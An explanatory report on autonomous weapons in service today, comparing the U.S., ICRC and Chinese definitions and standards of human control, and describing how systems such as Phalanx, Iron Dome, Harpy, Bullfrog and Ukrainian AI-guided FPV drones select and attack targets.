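# Autonomous weapons in use today: what they can do and how much humans control them

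## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does human control over it mean?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A landmine, for example, explodes when something steps on it or drives over it, and the person who laid it doesn't choose when that happens or who is hit. States agreed rules on sea mines that work this way as early as 1907. More recent examples include ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and small aircraft that circle until they detect a radar and then dive on it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation that regards itself as a guardian of the laws of war. According to its paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly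 in places without civilians, and a human operator supervises almost all of these weapons and can step in. Mines are the main exception, and armies have used them with far less restraint.

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), without agreeing on what the term covers. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the American push to put artificial intelligence into weapons has exposed the same lack of an agreed definition. Partly to avoid this problem, many diplomats and lawyers now focus less on the machine and more on what its users decide, when they decide it, and how much they know at the time.

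### One attack, five decisions

Suppose a crew wants to destroy the radars that guide an enemy's anti-aircraft missiles, but knows only that they are somewhere in a forty-kilometre strip of desert. The crew has a loitering munition, an expendable drone that carries a warhead, waits over an area and then dives on a target.

People made the first decision long before, when they *defined the targets*. A sensor cannot directly detect that something is "an enemy air-defence radar", so engineers and intelligence staff have to define a target profile, a pattern of sensor data that the weapon treats as a target. Here the pattern is the signal of certain radar models. Other weapons use a shape, a heat signature, or a speed and direction of travel. A profile describes a type of object, not a particular one. Next, the crew *limits the area and the time* by setting the strip and the hours in which the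 munition may attack, and then *activates the weapon*.

After launch, the munition searches by itself. When its receiver picks up a signal, its software compares the signal with the target profile. In some weapons, a match puts a mark on an operator's screen, and the weapon attacks only if the operator approves. In an autonomous weapon, a match triggers the attack without that approval. A person may still be able to stop the attack before impact, but only if they are watching, have a working link to the munition and notice in time that something is wrong.

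People still make decisions about how an autonomous weapon is used, but they make them earlier, when they know less, and do not approve each attack. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, treats this as the core of the problem: because the surroundings trigger the weapon, its user neither chooses nor knows the exact target, time or place. Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, said in a speech that such weapons "fire themselves when triggered by their environment, not by the user" (Defense One, 2021). The crew in the desert knows that radars of a certain type may come under attack in a certain strip during certain hours, but not which radar will be attacked or who will be standing beside it.

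Boulanin and colleagues sort the possible remedies into three kinds of control. Users can restrict the weapon by limiting its target types, area and duration of operation, and by having a way to switch it off. They can control the surroundings by choosing an empty place or using barriers to keep civilians out. They can also supervise the weapon while it runs and intervene. If a crew loses its radio link to a munition, it can use only the first two kinds of control, and if herders are crossing the desert that week, it can use only the first.

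### Three definitions

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces, classifies them by who selects the target. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator can override it. It is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Under the directive's glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a particular model of tank does not. A missile sent against a specific column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while the same missile sent against any tank of a given model is autonomous.

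The core of this definition dates from 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a ban, noted that the revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference. The directive's treatment of "fire and forget" missiles, some of which lock on to a target only after launch, is a bigger difficulty. The U.S. Department of Defense counts these as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on. The classification therefore depends on intentions and tactics as much as on hardware, and an outsider could not determine it by examining the missile. The wording may also change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a study by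 the Washington think tank CSIS.

The ICRC considers a weapon autonomous if, after a person activates it, information from its sensors triggers the use of force based on a generalised target profile. This definition includes mines, ships' close-in guns, active protection systems that intercept incoming projectiles, and certain loitering munitions. A weapon is not autonomous merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target defined beforehand.

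China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) has a different purpose, which is to mark off the weapons that a treaty should forbid. It lists five features of an "unacceptable" system:

1. It is lethal.
2. It operates without human intervention during the entire task.
3. Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
4. It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
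5. It learns by itself and extends its abilities beyond human expectations.

The proposed ban would cover weapons that have all five. "Acceptable" systems may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time.

The table applies the three approaches to four weapons. Only the ICRC classifies all four kinds of weapon more or less explicitly. The American entries, apart from the landmine, follow from the wording of the directive. The whole Chinese column is inferred, because the working paper does not classify particular weapons.

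| Weapon | U.S. Department of Defense | ICRC | China (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine set off by its victim | Outside the directive, which excludes mines by name | Autonomous, in a rudimentary form | Fits neither class: it does not learn, but nobody can suspend it at will |
| Ship's automatic gun | Autonomous and operator-supervised when in automatic mode | Autonomous | Acceptable, if the crew can halt it |
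| Radar-seeking loitering munition | Autonomous if it may attack any radar of a type; semi-autonomous if an operator picked the particular radar | Autonomous if a target profile triggers the strike | Not unacceptable if it follows a fixed profile; acceptable only if people can call it off |
| Drone that follows a target its operator marked | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not unacceptable, since a person chose the target; acceptable if the operator can break off |

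The American and ICRC columns match more closely than the public dispute over definitions suggests. They differ on landmines, which the US leaves out only because they are on its list of exclusions, since a mine does select and engage targets without further action by anyone. The ICRC includes mines because it regards them as a precedent. States first tried to restrict them, found that this did not protect civilians well enough, and most then banned anti-personnel mines outright in 1997.

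China's scheme is the outlier because it would outlaw little or nothing that is lawful today. It would ban only weapons with all five features, including killing regardless of the target, and customary law already forbids weapons that do this as indiscriminate by nature. A maker could also escape the ban by fitting an off switch. Canada's delegates asked whether the stress on lethality would still allow non-lethal weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that reports on the Geneva talks. China defends a narrow ban by arguing that autonomy at one stage of an attack need not cause indiscriminate harm, and that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defence.

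### Autonomy without AI, and AI without a trigger

Neither the American definition nor the ICRC's requires artificial intelligence. A pressure fuse, for example, contains no software. Many other weapons follow fixed rules of the form "if x happens, do y", so engineers can describe exactly what the machine will do. Its effects are harder to predict, as Boulanin and colleagues point out, because the same rule has different consequences depending on what surrounds the target at the time. Machine learning can add more uncertainty if the weapon keeps changing how it selects targets after activation. The ICRC thinks such a weapon would probably be indiscriminate by nature, since no commander could reasonably foresee what it would strike.

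Much military AI never fires anything. It steers unarmed reconnaissance drones, or it runs targeting decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for people to approve. The ICRC leaves these systems out of its definition because a person still decides. CSIS argues for including them because software that combines the sensor data, selects the targets and settles when to strike is itself part of the weapon, whichever drone or missile delivers the explosive. The disagreement is over what the person approving the targets actually does. An officer who investigates each proposal has made the decision, but if the officer merely agrees, the software has in effect picked the target, and a definition based only on the munition will leave that software out.

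### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and journalists usually describe human control with three labels. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack, as with most semi-autonomous weapons. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. This corresponds to the directive's operator-supervised weapons. With the human *out of the loop*, no person can intervene after the weapon is activated.

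The labels describe whether a person can intervene, but not whether that person has the time and information to do it well. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears on a ship's sensors six kilometres away arrives in twenty seconds. In that time, the supervisor of an automatic gun has to notice the alarm, work out whether the object might be a friendly aircraft, and halt the gun if it is. The supervisor is on the loop, but may be able to do very little. Poor information can also limit control. An operator who sees a blurred shape marked "tank" can refuse permission to attack, but cannot check whether it is one. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article for military readers, concludes that forces may have to design and use these weapons at human speed, and that users must understand both the weapon and the place where it will operate.

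The labels therefore do not rank weapons by how much control people have. A commander who releases a munition with no radio link to spend twenty minutes searching an empty stretch of sea for one class of warship may be surer of the outcome than an operator who approves a strike on a screen every few seconds.

Official statements add to the confusion. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revised American targeting doctrine that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine concerns the future and the official was describing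 the present. But the official did not explain which decisions are critical, and an assurance about AI technologies may not cover a gun that fires automatically by fixed rules.

### What the law asks of the attacker

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, has three basic rules on attacks. *Distinction* means that attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Military objectives are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite advantage at the time. Attackers may not target fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to defend themselves. *Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions* require attackers to do everything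 feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that it would break the other rules.

These duties bind people and require them to judge changing circumstances. A house stops being a military objective when the soldiers leave it. A civilian lorry borrowed by an army is a lawful target while it carries troops to the front, but probably not the day after. Someone attacking a particular lorry can look first, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge beforehand. The ICRC draws the strict conclusion that the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while active, would be lawful. This is manageable for warships in open water but close to impossible for lorries. For people, whose status can change within seconds, the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a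 realistic case without a serious risk of violations.

Lawyers disagree over whether better technology could lift these limits. Some of the experts Boulanin and colleagues consulted think engineers may eventually build weapons that overcome the difficulties, so that users will need less control during an attack. Others think that the law requires human judgement of value and context however good the machine becomes, and that no formula can determine how many civilian lives a radar is worth. Both groups accept that users must at least control how and where the weapon is used, and how people interact with it.

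### Two standards of control

There are two competing standards for how much human involvement is enough. Campaigners and many states want *meaningful human control*, which means that a person has enough understanding, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it. The U.S. Department of Defense instead requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can exercise *appropriate levels of human judgment*.

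The American standard does not require anyone to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding to deploy the weapon and by setting its targets, area and hours. In a 2018 white paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment may differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. This flexibility is sensible, since a ship might well sink if a sailor had to authorise every burst from a gun defending it against a volley of missiles. But it also leaves the standard vague. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the standard's wording has never been clearly defined, and a Senate committee tried to make it more specific in a draft defence bill in June 2026. The bill would require, among other things, that human operators be able to supervise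 the weapons.

Meaningful human control is also imprecisely defined. Its supporters differ over how and when people must exercise it, and not all of them demand approval of each attack. The ICRC, for example, would allow some autonomous weapons under tight limits on targets, area and duration, so that people can exercise judgement and control "in relation to a specific attack". The standards differ on whether early decisions can make up for the lack of later ones. Grounded Curiosity argues that human input in earlier phases cannot substitute for control during use.

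The radar-seeking munition could probably satisfy both standards if it flew over an empty desert for one hour, with a crew that knew the profile and could call it off. It would fail the test of meaningful control if it flew over a town for six hours without a link, because nobody could know who was near the radar when it dived. Under the American standard, whether it passed would depend on what the department considered appropriate for that weapon and mission.

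## Which weapons in service already fire without a further human decision?

Weapons that fire without a further human decision are old and widespread. During the Second World War, engineers at Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56. By 2017, at least 89 countries owned automatic air defences, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The survey's counts are now nine years old, but its description of how the weapons work is less dated. Radars and computers have improved since the Mark 56, but the principle is the same. A radar tracks whatever approaches, and a computer applies fixed rules to choose what to shoot.

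Most of these weapons defend a ship, a town or a vehicle against something that will hit it within seconds or minutes. A smaller group attacks radars, armoured vehicles or vessels in places where nobody may be under immediate threat. A few guns can also aim at people, but it is disputed whether any of them fires by itself.

### Guns and missiles that defend a ship

The Phalanx is an American rapid-fire gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles. When its radar detects an object, its software checks whether the object is coming closer, whether its current path would hit the ship, and whether its speed is within a set range. The software treats an object that passes all three checks as a target. The crew can adjust the speed limits.

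This target profile contains no description of a missile, so a friendly aircraft flying fast and straight at the ship could also fit it. Larger missile-defence systems often carry equipment that sends a radio query to an approaching aircraft and waits for a coded answer, but guns like the Phalanx seldom do. Even that equipment can only confirm friends, because an aircraft that doesn't answer may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend with a broken transmitter. Crews reduce the risk by loading the flight paths of airliners and friendly aircraft into the system and marking zones where it is safe to fire.

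In automatic mode, the Phalanx fires as soon as an object fits its target profile. If several objects fit, it generally fires at the most imminent threat first. People define the target profile, switch the mode on and can halt the gun, but they do not approve each attack.

Aegis, the US Navy's combat system, connects a warship's radars to its missiles and also handles offensive missions. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, crews reserve its fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. Air defence systems of this kind also have a mode in which an operator must approve every launch. The same ship can therefore switch between having a human approve each launch ("in the loop") and having one supervise automatic launches ("on the loop") without any change to its hardware.

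### How much time is there to approve a shot?

Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile nine kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second. The missile will arrive in 30 seconds. If the ship's gun can only hit it over the last 1.5 kilometres, firing has to begin 25 seconds after detection. The radar and computer need part of that time to establish a track and aim. Rapier, a British air defence missile system, takes six seconds from detection to launch. If the ship's system takes as long, a person has 19 seconds to read the screen, think and approve.

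A trained operator could probably do that for one missile. If four missiles arrive together, the operator has less than five seconds for each. A single missile flying at 900 metres a second, more than twice the speed of sound, leaves the operator just over two seconds. The 1.5 kilometres is an illustrative figure, not the range of a particular gun, but a different figure would still leave the operator too little time in the harder cases.

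A person can therefore approve each shot against some missiles but not others, depending on how early the radar detects them, how fast they fly and how many there are. Even an operator who accepts every recommendation slows the response, according to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website. The article attributes the automatic modes of Aegis and the US Navy's close-in guns to this delay, which the Navy recognised as a problem decades ago.

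However, the argument justifies automatic fire only at things that are about to kill the crew, not at targets that are slow, stationary or threatening nobody at that moment.

### Rocket interceptors and tank defences

Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, protects an area rather than a point. It calculates where an incoming rocket will land and, if nothing of value is there, can recommend holding fire to save interceptors. Its target profile therefore includes a map as well as a trajectory, and people must decide beforehand which places on the map are worth protecting.

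Iron Dome's crew can require approval for each launch or let the system launch by itself under supervision. Boulanin and Verbruggen expected the choice to depend on the kind of threat and how soon it would strike, but found too little public information to compare the rules that different forces follow. An outsider cannot tell from this how often Iron Dome fires without approval.

Trophy, an Israeli active protection system fitted to tanks, detects anti-tank missiles and rocket-propelled grenades by their speed and path and fires at them just before they hit. Boulanin and Verbruggen examined 17 models of active protection system, and all were designed to detect threats and fire at them without human involvement. A model that needs 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is launched from at least 400 metres away, a distance that a missile flying at 300 metres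 a second covers in 1.3 seconds.

The tank's crew can switch such a system off, but in practice they cannot stop a particular interception, because it is over before they realize it has begun. They control the system almost entirely by deciding when to have it on. That decision matters because many models use explosive rounds, which can injure soldiers or civilians near the vehicle. The American military gave this risk as one reason for hesitating to buy them. Israel's use of Trophy in Gaza in 2014 reportedly caused no civilian casualties, but one short campaign is little evidence of how safe these systems are in crowded streets.

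### Sentry guns

A sentry gun is a turret with cameras and infrared sensors that monitor a border or the edge of a base. Unlike the Phalanx, it usually targets people. Its sensors detect heat and movement, so they cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian.

The best-known example is South Korea's SGR-A1, which Samsung Techwin developed with Korea University. A 2008 study at California Polytechnic State University described a fully automatic firing mode, and several news outlets repeated the claim. The company denied it in 2010, saying the robots could watch automatically but not fire on their own at what they detected. Boulanin and Verbruggen also describe a gun that only alerts an operator, who then takes over, speaks to the intruder through the gun's audio equipment and decides whether to shoot. Each gun reportedly needs at least two people, an operator and a commander.

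The evidence favours the company, although much of it comes from the company itself and from press reports. The project was so secret that the gun could have had an automatic mode that was never used. Either way, the gun is a poor example of an autonomous weapon in service, because the South Korean army had retired it by 2017. The army tested it in Afghanistan and Iraq but never placed it in the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas, where the 1953 armistice prohibits such weapons.

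Another South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, has better evidence of an automatic mode. Its maker, DODAAM, originally designed it to detect, warn and shoot without an operator. Prospective buyers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and then fire manually. It kept supervised and unsupervised automatic modes as options. According to DODAAM, every user in 2017 had chosen the password mode. A buyer could presumably change that setting without changing the gun, and outsiders would not see the difference.

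### Weapons that search or lie in wait

The Harpy works like the radar-seeking munition in the previous section's desert example. Israel developed it after the 1982 war in Lebanon, in which Israeli forces had successfully attacked air defences with decoy drones and radar-homing missiles. The Harpy reaches its search area by satellite navigation or along a programmed route. Later models can follow priority rules and switch to a secondary target if they do not find the preferred one. A successor, the Harpy NG, can stay in the air for nine hours.

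Boulanin and Verbruggen counted only four loitering munitions in operation that could find, track and attack targets by themselves after launch, all of them Israeli. The original Harpy always works this way. The other three, the Harpy NG, the Harop and the Orbiter 1K, also have a mode in which an operator supervises the attack through cameras and can call it off until a few seconds before impact. Their automatic mode seems to be reserved for attacks on air defences. When Azerbaijan used the Harop against Armenian forces in April 2016, it reportedly kept an operator in the loop. The munitions hit six targets, including air defences, artillery and a bus full of volunteers.

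The survey's chapter on guided missiles describes one, the British Dual-Mode Brimstone, that can select and attack targets autonomously, although the survey's summary calls loitering weapons the only offensive type known to do so. Users can assign the Brimstone an area instead of a specific target. Its radar then searches the area for armoured vehicles and reportedly rejects cars, buses and buildings. Before launch, the operator has to judge whether civilians or friendly troops may be in the area. After launch, the missile works alone unless the operator chooses to guide it with a laser.

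Encapsulated torpedo mines also fire without a further human decision. Each is a torpedo in a container that waits underwater. When its sensors detect the sound of a passing vessel that fits the chosen profile, usually a submarine's, the container releases the torpedo, which homes in on the vessel. The mine can therefore hit vessels too far away for an ordinary sea mine to damage. The people who lay it choose the profile and the place, but normally cannot approve or stop the attack.

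The table shows which decisions people keep in each case. "Limit" means limiting the area and time of operation.

| Weapon | What it senses | Target profile | What triggers fire | Human decisions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Radar echoes | Object on course to hit the ship, within a set range of speeds | A match | Define, activate, limit, stop |
| Aegis, automatic mode | Radar echoes | Anti-ship cruise missile | A match | Define, activate, limit, stop |
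| Iron Dome | Radar echoes | Rocket or missile predicted to land in a protected place | Approval, or a match in automatic mode | All five with approval; otherwise all except approval |
| Trophy | Radar echoes | Projectile about to hit the vehicle | A match | Define, activate, limit; stop only by switching the system off beforehand |
| Harpy, original model | Radar signals | Emissions of listed radar types | A match | Define, activate, limit |
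| Encapsulated torpedo mine | Underwater sound | Sound of a type of vessel | A match | Define, activate by laying, limit mainly by place |
| SGR-A1 (retired) | Visible light and heat | Heat and movement of a person | An operator, according to the maker | All five, unless it had an automatic mode |
| Super aEgis II | Visible light and heat | Heat and movement of a person | An operator in the mode that users chose; a match in the other two | All five in that mode; no approval in the others, and no live supervision in one of them |

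### Why governments tolerate most of them

The defensive weapons in the table have caused far less diplomatic alarm than one might expect from the phrase "autonomous weapon", partly because they fire at objects rather than people. A missile cannot be a civilian or surrender, so almost none of the difficult judgements that the law requires about people arise. The remaining risks are harming people nearby and mistaking an aircraft for a missile.

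They also work in a small space that their users know well. A Phalanx covers the water and air around one ship. It can fire at fast attack boats as well as incoming projectiles, while its land-based relative, Centurion, can engage only incoming projectiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the difference mainly to the higher risk of hitting the wrong thing on land.

Crews can limit the automatic mode to the minutes when they expect an attack, so conditions have little time to change between the human decision and the shot. They also watch the weapon while it is on. This is the weakest of these safeguards, because people under pressure make mistakes, as the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* did when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. But a person watching can still switch off a gun that has begun to malfunction. When Trophy is mounted on an uncrewed vehicle, it reportedly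 shuts down if it loses the link to its remote operator.

States have begun to write down similar conditions. According to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, the chair of the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons proposed in April 2026 that states keep these weapons under a responsible chain of command, anticipate and control their effects, prevent them from significantly changing their mission parameters, be able to deactivate them in time, and confine them to a defined perimeter. A Phalanx on a warship at sea can meet all these conditions.

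The Harpy attacks objects, and it finds them by the signal of a military radar, a much narrower target profile than any fast incoming object. Its users can set a perimeter, and its targeting rules do not change in flight. But the perimeter may lie deep in enemy territory, where users cannot see who is near the radar, and the original model gives them no chance to approve the attack. Because the Harpy can fly for several hours, their knowledge of the area goes out of date while it is still searching.

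The munition's users also cannot justify automatic operation by a lack of time. No missile is about to hit them, and the Harop, a similar munition, carries a camera and can wait for an operator. A better argument is that the munition has to work far behind enemy lines, where a radio link may fail. Defenders can also point out that armed forces have long used anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals in much the same way. The comparison is fair for the target profile but weaker for time, because the surroundings can change far less during a missile's flight of a few minutes than while a drone circles for hours.

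Some armed forces shared these doubts. Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States all began developing loitering munitions that could attack by themselves, but cancelled them before any entered service. Cost and technical problems contributed, but Boulanin and Verbruggen name the controversy over autonomous targeting as a key reason. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times. Israel went on to export the Harpy and similar weapons to many countries.

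### Bullfrog and the new counter-drone guns

Cheap drones have created new demand for automatic guns. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a robotic turret that the Texas company Allen Control Systems builds around existing machine guns. The Marines will add it to their Light Marine Air Defense Integrated System, a pair of small all-terrain vehicles. One is the command vehicle and the other carries electronic equipment to deter drones, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Jamming does little against drones that fly without a radio link, so the Marines need a gun to shoot at those.

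The Marine version holds a 7.62 mm machine gun that fires up to 850 rounds a minute and reaches about 800 metres. It finds and follows drones with cameras and image-recognition software. It emits no radar signal, so an enemy cannot locate it by its transmissions, according to Il Giornale's *Il “cannone robot” dei Marines contro gli sciami di droni*. The initial contract is for a prototype and worth only 6.2 million dollars, but Allen Control Systems says the US Army and Navy have already deployed the turret.

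According to Allen Control Systems, an operator has to approve each burst its gun turret fires at a target. The gun fires about 14 rounds a second, so the operator does not approve each round. In the prototype described in Mathews (2025), *Gun turret startup Allen Control Systems raises $30 million Series A round*, the software aimed and a person pressed a button to fire. The company told Mathews that humans remained in full control. The Marine version also presents targets to an operator for approval, according to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people*.

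Accounts differ on whether a human must approve each engagement by the Bullfrog turret. Sengupta's *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE* calls it "fully autonomous" with a human "on the loop", which would mean that it fires unless someone intervenes. The Firearm Blog's *Marine Corps Pairs Autonomous M240 Turret w/ Expeditionary Air Defense* may reconcile the accounts. It reports that the turret has autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, but that an operator authorises every engagement in both. Allen Control Systems sells Bullfrog as an "autonomous weapon system" and did not mention approval when it announced the Marine contract.

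Most of the evidence therefore suggests that Bullfrog is semi-autonomous under the US definition, because a person selects each target before the gun fires. JURIST lists it among fielded autonomous weapons, which is inaccurate if the company's account is correct. But the company describes a restriction set in software. It has said that Bullfrog has "robust software protections" against fully autonomous attacks, including attacks on people. The turret already detects, tracks and aims by itself, so the need for human approval may be all that separates it from a gun that fires on its own, and a later version of the software could presumably remove that requirement.

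The same software also affects what Bullfrog can target. Company footage shows it switching from drones to targets on the ground, and the company confirms that it can identify and target people, as TechSpot reports. Phalanx's speed limits keep it from targeting someone on foot, but Bullfrog's cameras impose no such restriction, so Bullfrog is more like the sentry guns than its advertising suggests.

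Approving each shot is easier here than on a warship, at least against a single drone. A drone flying at 40 metres a second takes 20 seconds to cross the gun's 800-metre range. If ten arrive at once, the operator has two seconds for each and faces the same pressure that led the Navy to automatic modes. The company has agreed with the radar maker Echodyne to develop a combined system that would direct Bullfrog's cameras to a drone sooner, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Echodyne, ACS team to integrate radar with Bullfrog counter-drone weapon system*. This would give the operator more time to decide, but the radar's transmissions would make the weapon easier to detect than it is with cameras alone.

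Developers are also mounting guns on uncrewed vehicles. Allen Control Systems has shown the Bullfrog turret on the ULTRA, an uncrewed buggy that plans its own route and can travel about 160 kilometres (Indian Defense News, *Robotic ULTRA UGV With Bullfrog Turret Showcases Future of Counter-Drone Warfare*, 2026). Any operator approving its fire would have to do so over a data link and would see little beyond what the vehicle's sensors transmit. If the link failed, the gun would have to stop defending the troops around it or fire without approval.

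In a trial by BAE Systems, a gun on an uncrewed boat still needed human approval to fire. The British company put its control system on a 14-metre fast boat with a remotely operated gun. An operator identified the target as a threat and authorised the attack, and the gun could then fire only at that target, according to Naval Today's *BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat* (2026). BAE says that the system scored direct hits from about a kilometre, while a former Royal Marine operating the gun by hand had to approach to about 500 metres for similar results. The article describes fire at one designated target, so it does not show whether an operator could approve each attack if a dozen boats came at once.

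## What does an AI-guided attack drone do by itself, and what does its operator decide?

The attack drones that Ukraine builds and uses most are FPV ("first-person view") drones, small aircraft that carry an explosive charge. A pilot watches live video from a camera in the drone's nose and steers it into the target. Some of these drones now have terminal guidance, software that takes over for the last stretch of the flight, usually after the pilot has marked a target. Drones with this software are more like the gun on BAE's boat than the Harpy, which finds its own targets.

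Kateryna Bondar's CSIS report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) describes how AI-guided drone strikes work. It draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

### One strike, from launch to impact

Suppose a crew has orders to attack Russian supply lorries on a road a few kilometres behind the front. Its drone carries the VGI-9, a guidance system that manufacturers told CSIS is one of the most widely used.

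Before launch, people choose the road, the hour and the kind of target. The pilot then enters a code that unlocks the targeting function for that mission, and the drone takes off.

During flight, the pilot steers by hand, and the screen shows how badly enemy jamming is disrupting the link. A jammer drowns out the pilot's signal by transmitting powerful radio energy on the frequencies the drone uses. If the interference grows, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode, which holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed zone. In this mode, the drone flies by itself but doesn't search for targets.

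The pilot searches the video for a lorry. Many drones still use cheap analogue cameras with poor resolution, and the signal can lag by two or three seconds. A lorry driving at 40 kilometres an hour moves 22 to 33 metres in that time, which is one reason pilots miss moving targets even when nobody is jamming the signal.

When the pilot recognises a lorry, they approve the attack by locking the system on to it. With a similar module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, the pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the vehicle.

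An attack drone can lose its operator's signal because of jamming or because it descends behind a hill or a building. Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment, each covering a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. Once the signal is lost, a drone without guidance software is almost impossible to steer, but one with terminal guidance continues toward the target its software already has.

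**Terminal guidance.** In The Fourth Law's module, one algorithm follows the marked object through the video while another controls the flight. A neural network, a program that has learned from example images, keeps refining the outline of the target. This kind of tracking doesn't depend on identifying the object, so if the pilot had marked an ambulance by mistake, the software could follow it just as well. As long as the link holds, the VGI-9's pilot can still make small corrections, such as steering towards a weaker part of the vehicle.

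The drone hits the lorry and explodes, though not necessarily where the pilot would have preferred. Operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius".

The pilot can lose the ability to stop the attack before the drone arrives. As an illustration, if the pilot locks on to a lorry from 500 metres and the drone flies at 25 metres a second, the approach takes 20 seconds. If a jammer cuts the link 250 metres from the lorry, nobody can intervene in the last ten seconds. In 20 seconds, a lorry travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 220 metres, enough to leave an open road and enter a village street. Whatever the actual speeds, the pilot has to judge a scene that may change before the drone arrives.

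The drone remains semi-autonomous under the US definition because an operator selected the target. Official language often obscures this. In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* (2026), Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes the last stretch as "fully autonomous mode", meaning that the pilot's hands are off the controls, but it also says there that a human still decides whether to strike.

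### What changes if the software may pick the target

To find a lorry by itself, a drone needs automatic target recognition, software that detects objects in the video and classifies them by comparison with what it has learned before tracking them. A Ukrainian kit called ZIR, about the size of a bar of soap, can classify objects as infantry, civilian cars, minivans, lorries, artillery or tanks, among others. CSIS reports that it locks on from a kilometre away and can operate by itself for up to three kilometres.

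Recognition software can draw boxes around possible targets on the pilot's screen and wait for the pilot to pick one, or it can pass a box straight to the terminal guidance. In an intermediate arrangement, the software proposes a target that the pilot can barely see. A Ukrainian soldier told Martyshchenko and other Radio Svoboda reporters in *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it") that a pilot may not even see a target that the AI detects from a kilometre away and marks with a square. A pilot who accepts that square has approved the attack, but relies on the software to judge that there is something there worth attacking.

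The table compares the strike on the lorry with the same strike by a drone whose software may choose.

| Stage | Operator marks the target | Software may pick the target |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | People choose the mission, area and time, and activate the drone | People do the same, and must also fix the permitted types of target |
| Flight | Pilot steers; software may hold a steady course | Pilot or software steers to the area |
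| Search | Pilot watches the video, perhaps with software highlighting objects | Software compares the video with its target profiles |
| Choice of target | Pilot marks one lorry | Software selects an object that matches |
| Link lost before the choice | No attack, unless the pilot regains the link | Search and attack can continue |
| Link lost after the choice | Software completes the attack; nobody can stop it | The same |
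| Impact | Software steers | Software steers |

Whether the software may choose targets matters most when the drone loses its link before anyone has chosen one. Jamming prevents the attack if only a pilot can mark targets, but otherwise the drone can still attack without a person choosing the target. One of the experts in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes an arrangement in which the operator guides the drone to the target area and the drone searches for and identifies the target independently if contact fails. He thinks it is still too early for fully autonomous weapons, because an error on a long flight could endanger friendly forces or civilians.

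Companies tend to approach this point in stages. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, described a five-step plan to CSIS. The first step, terminal guidance, was already in use at the front. The next four were drones that drop a bomb and return, automatic target recognition, navigation without satellites, and automatic take-off and landing. Only target recognition affects who chooses the target. The other steps automate the pilot's flying or remove the need for a pilot at the launch site.

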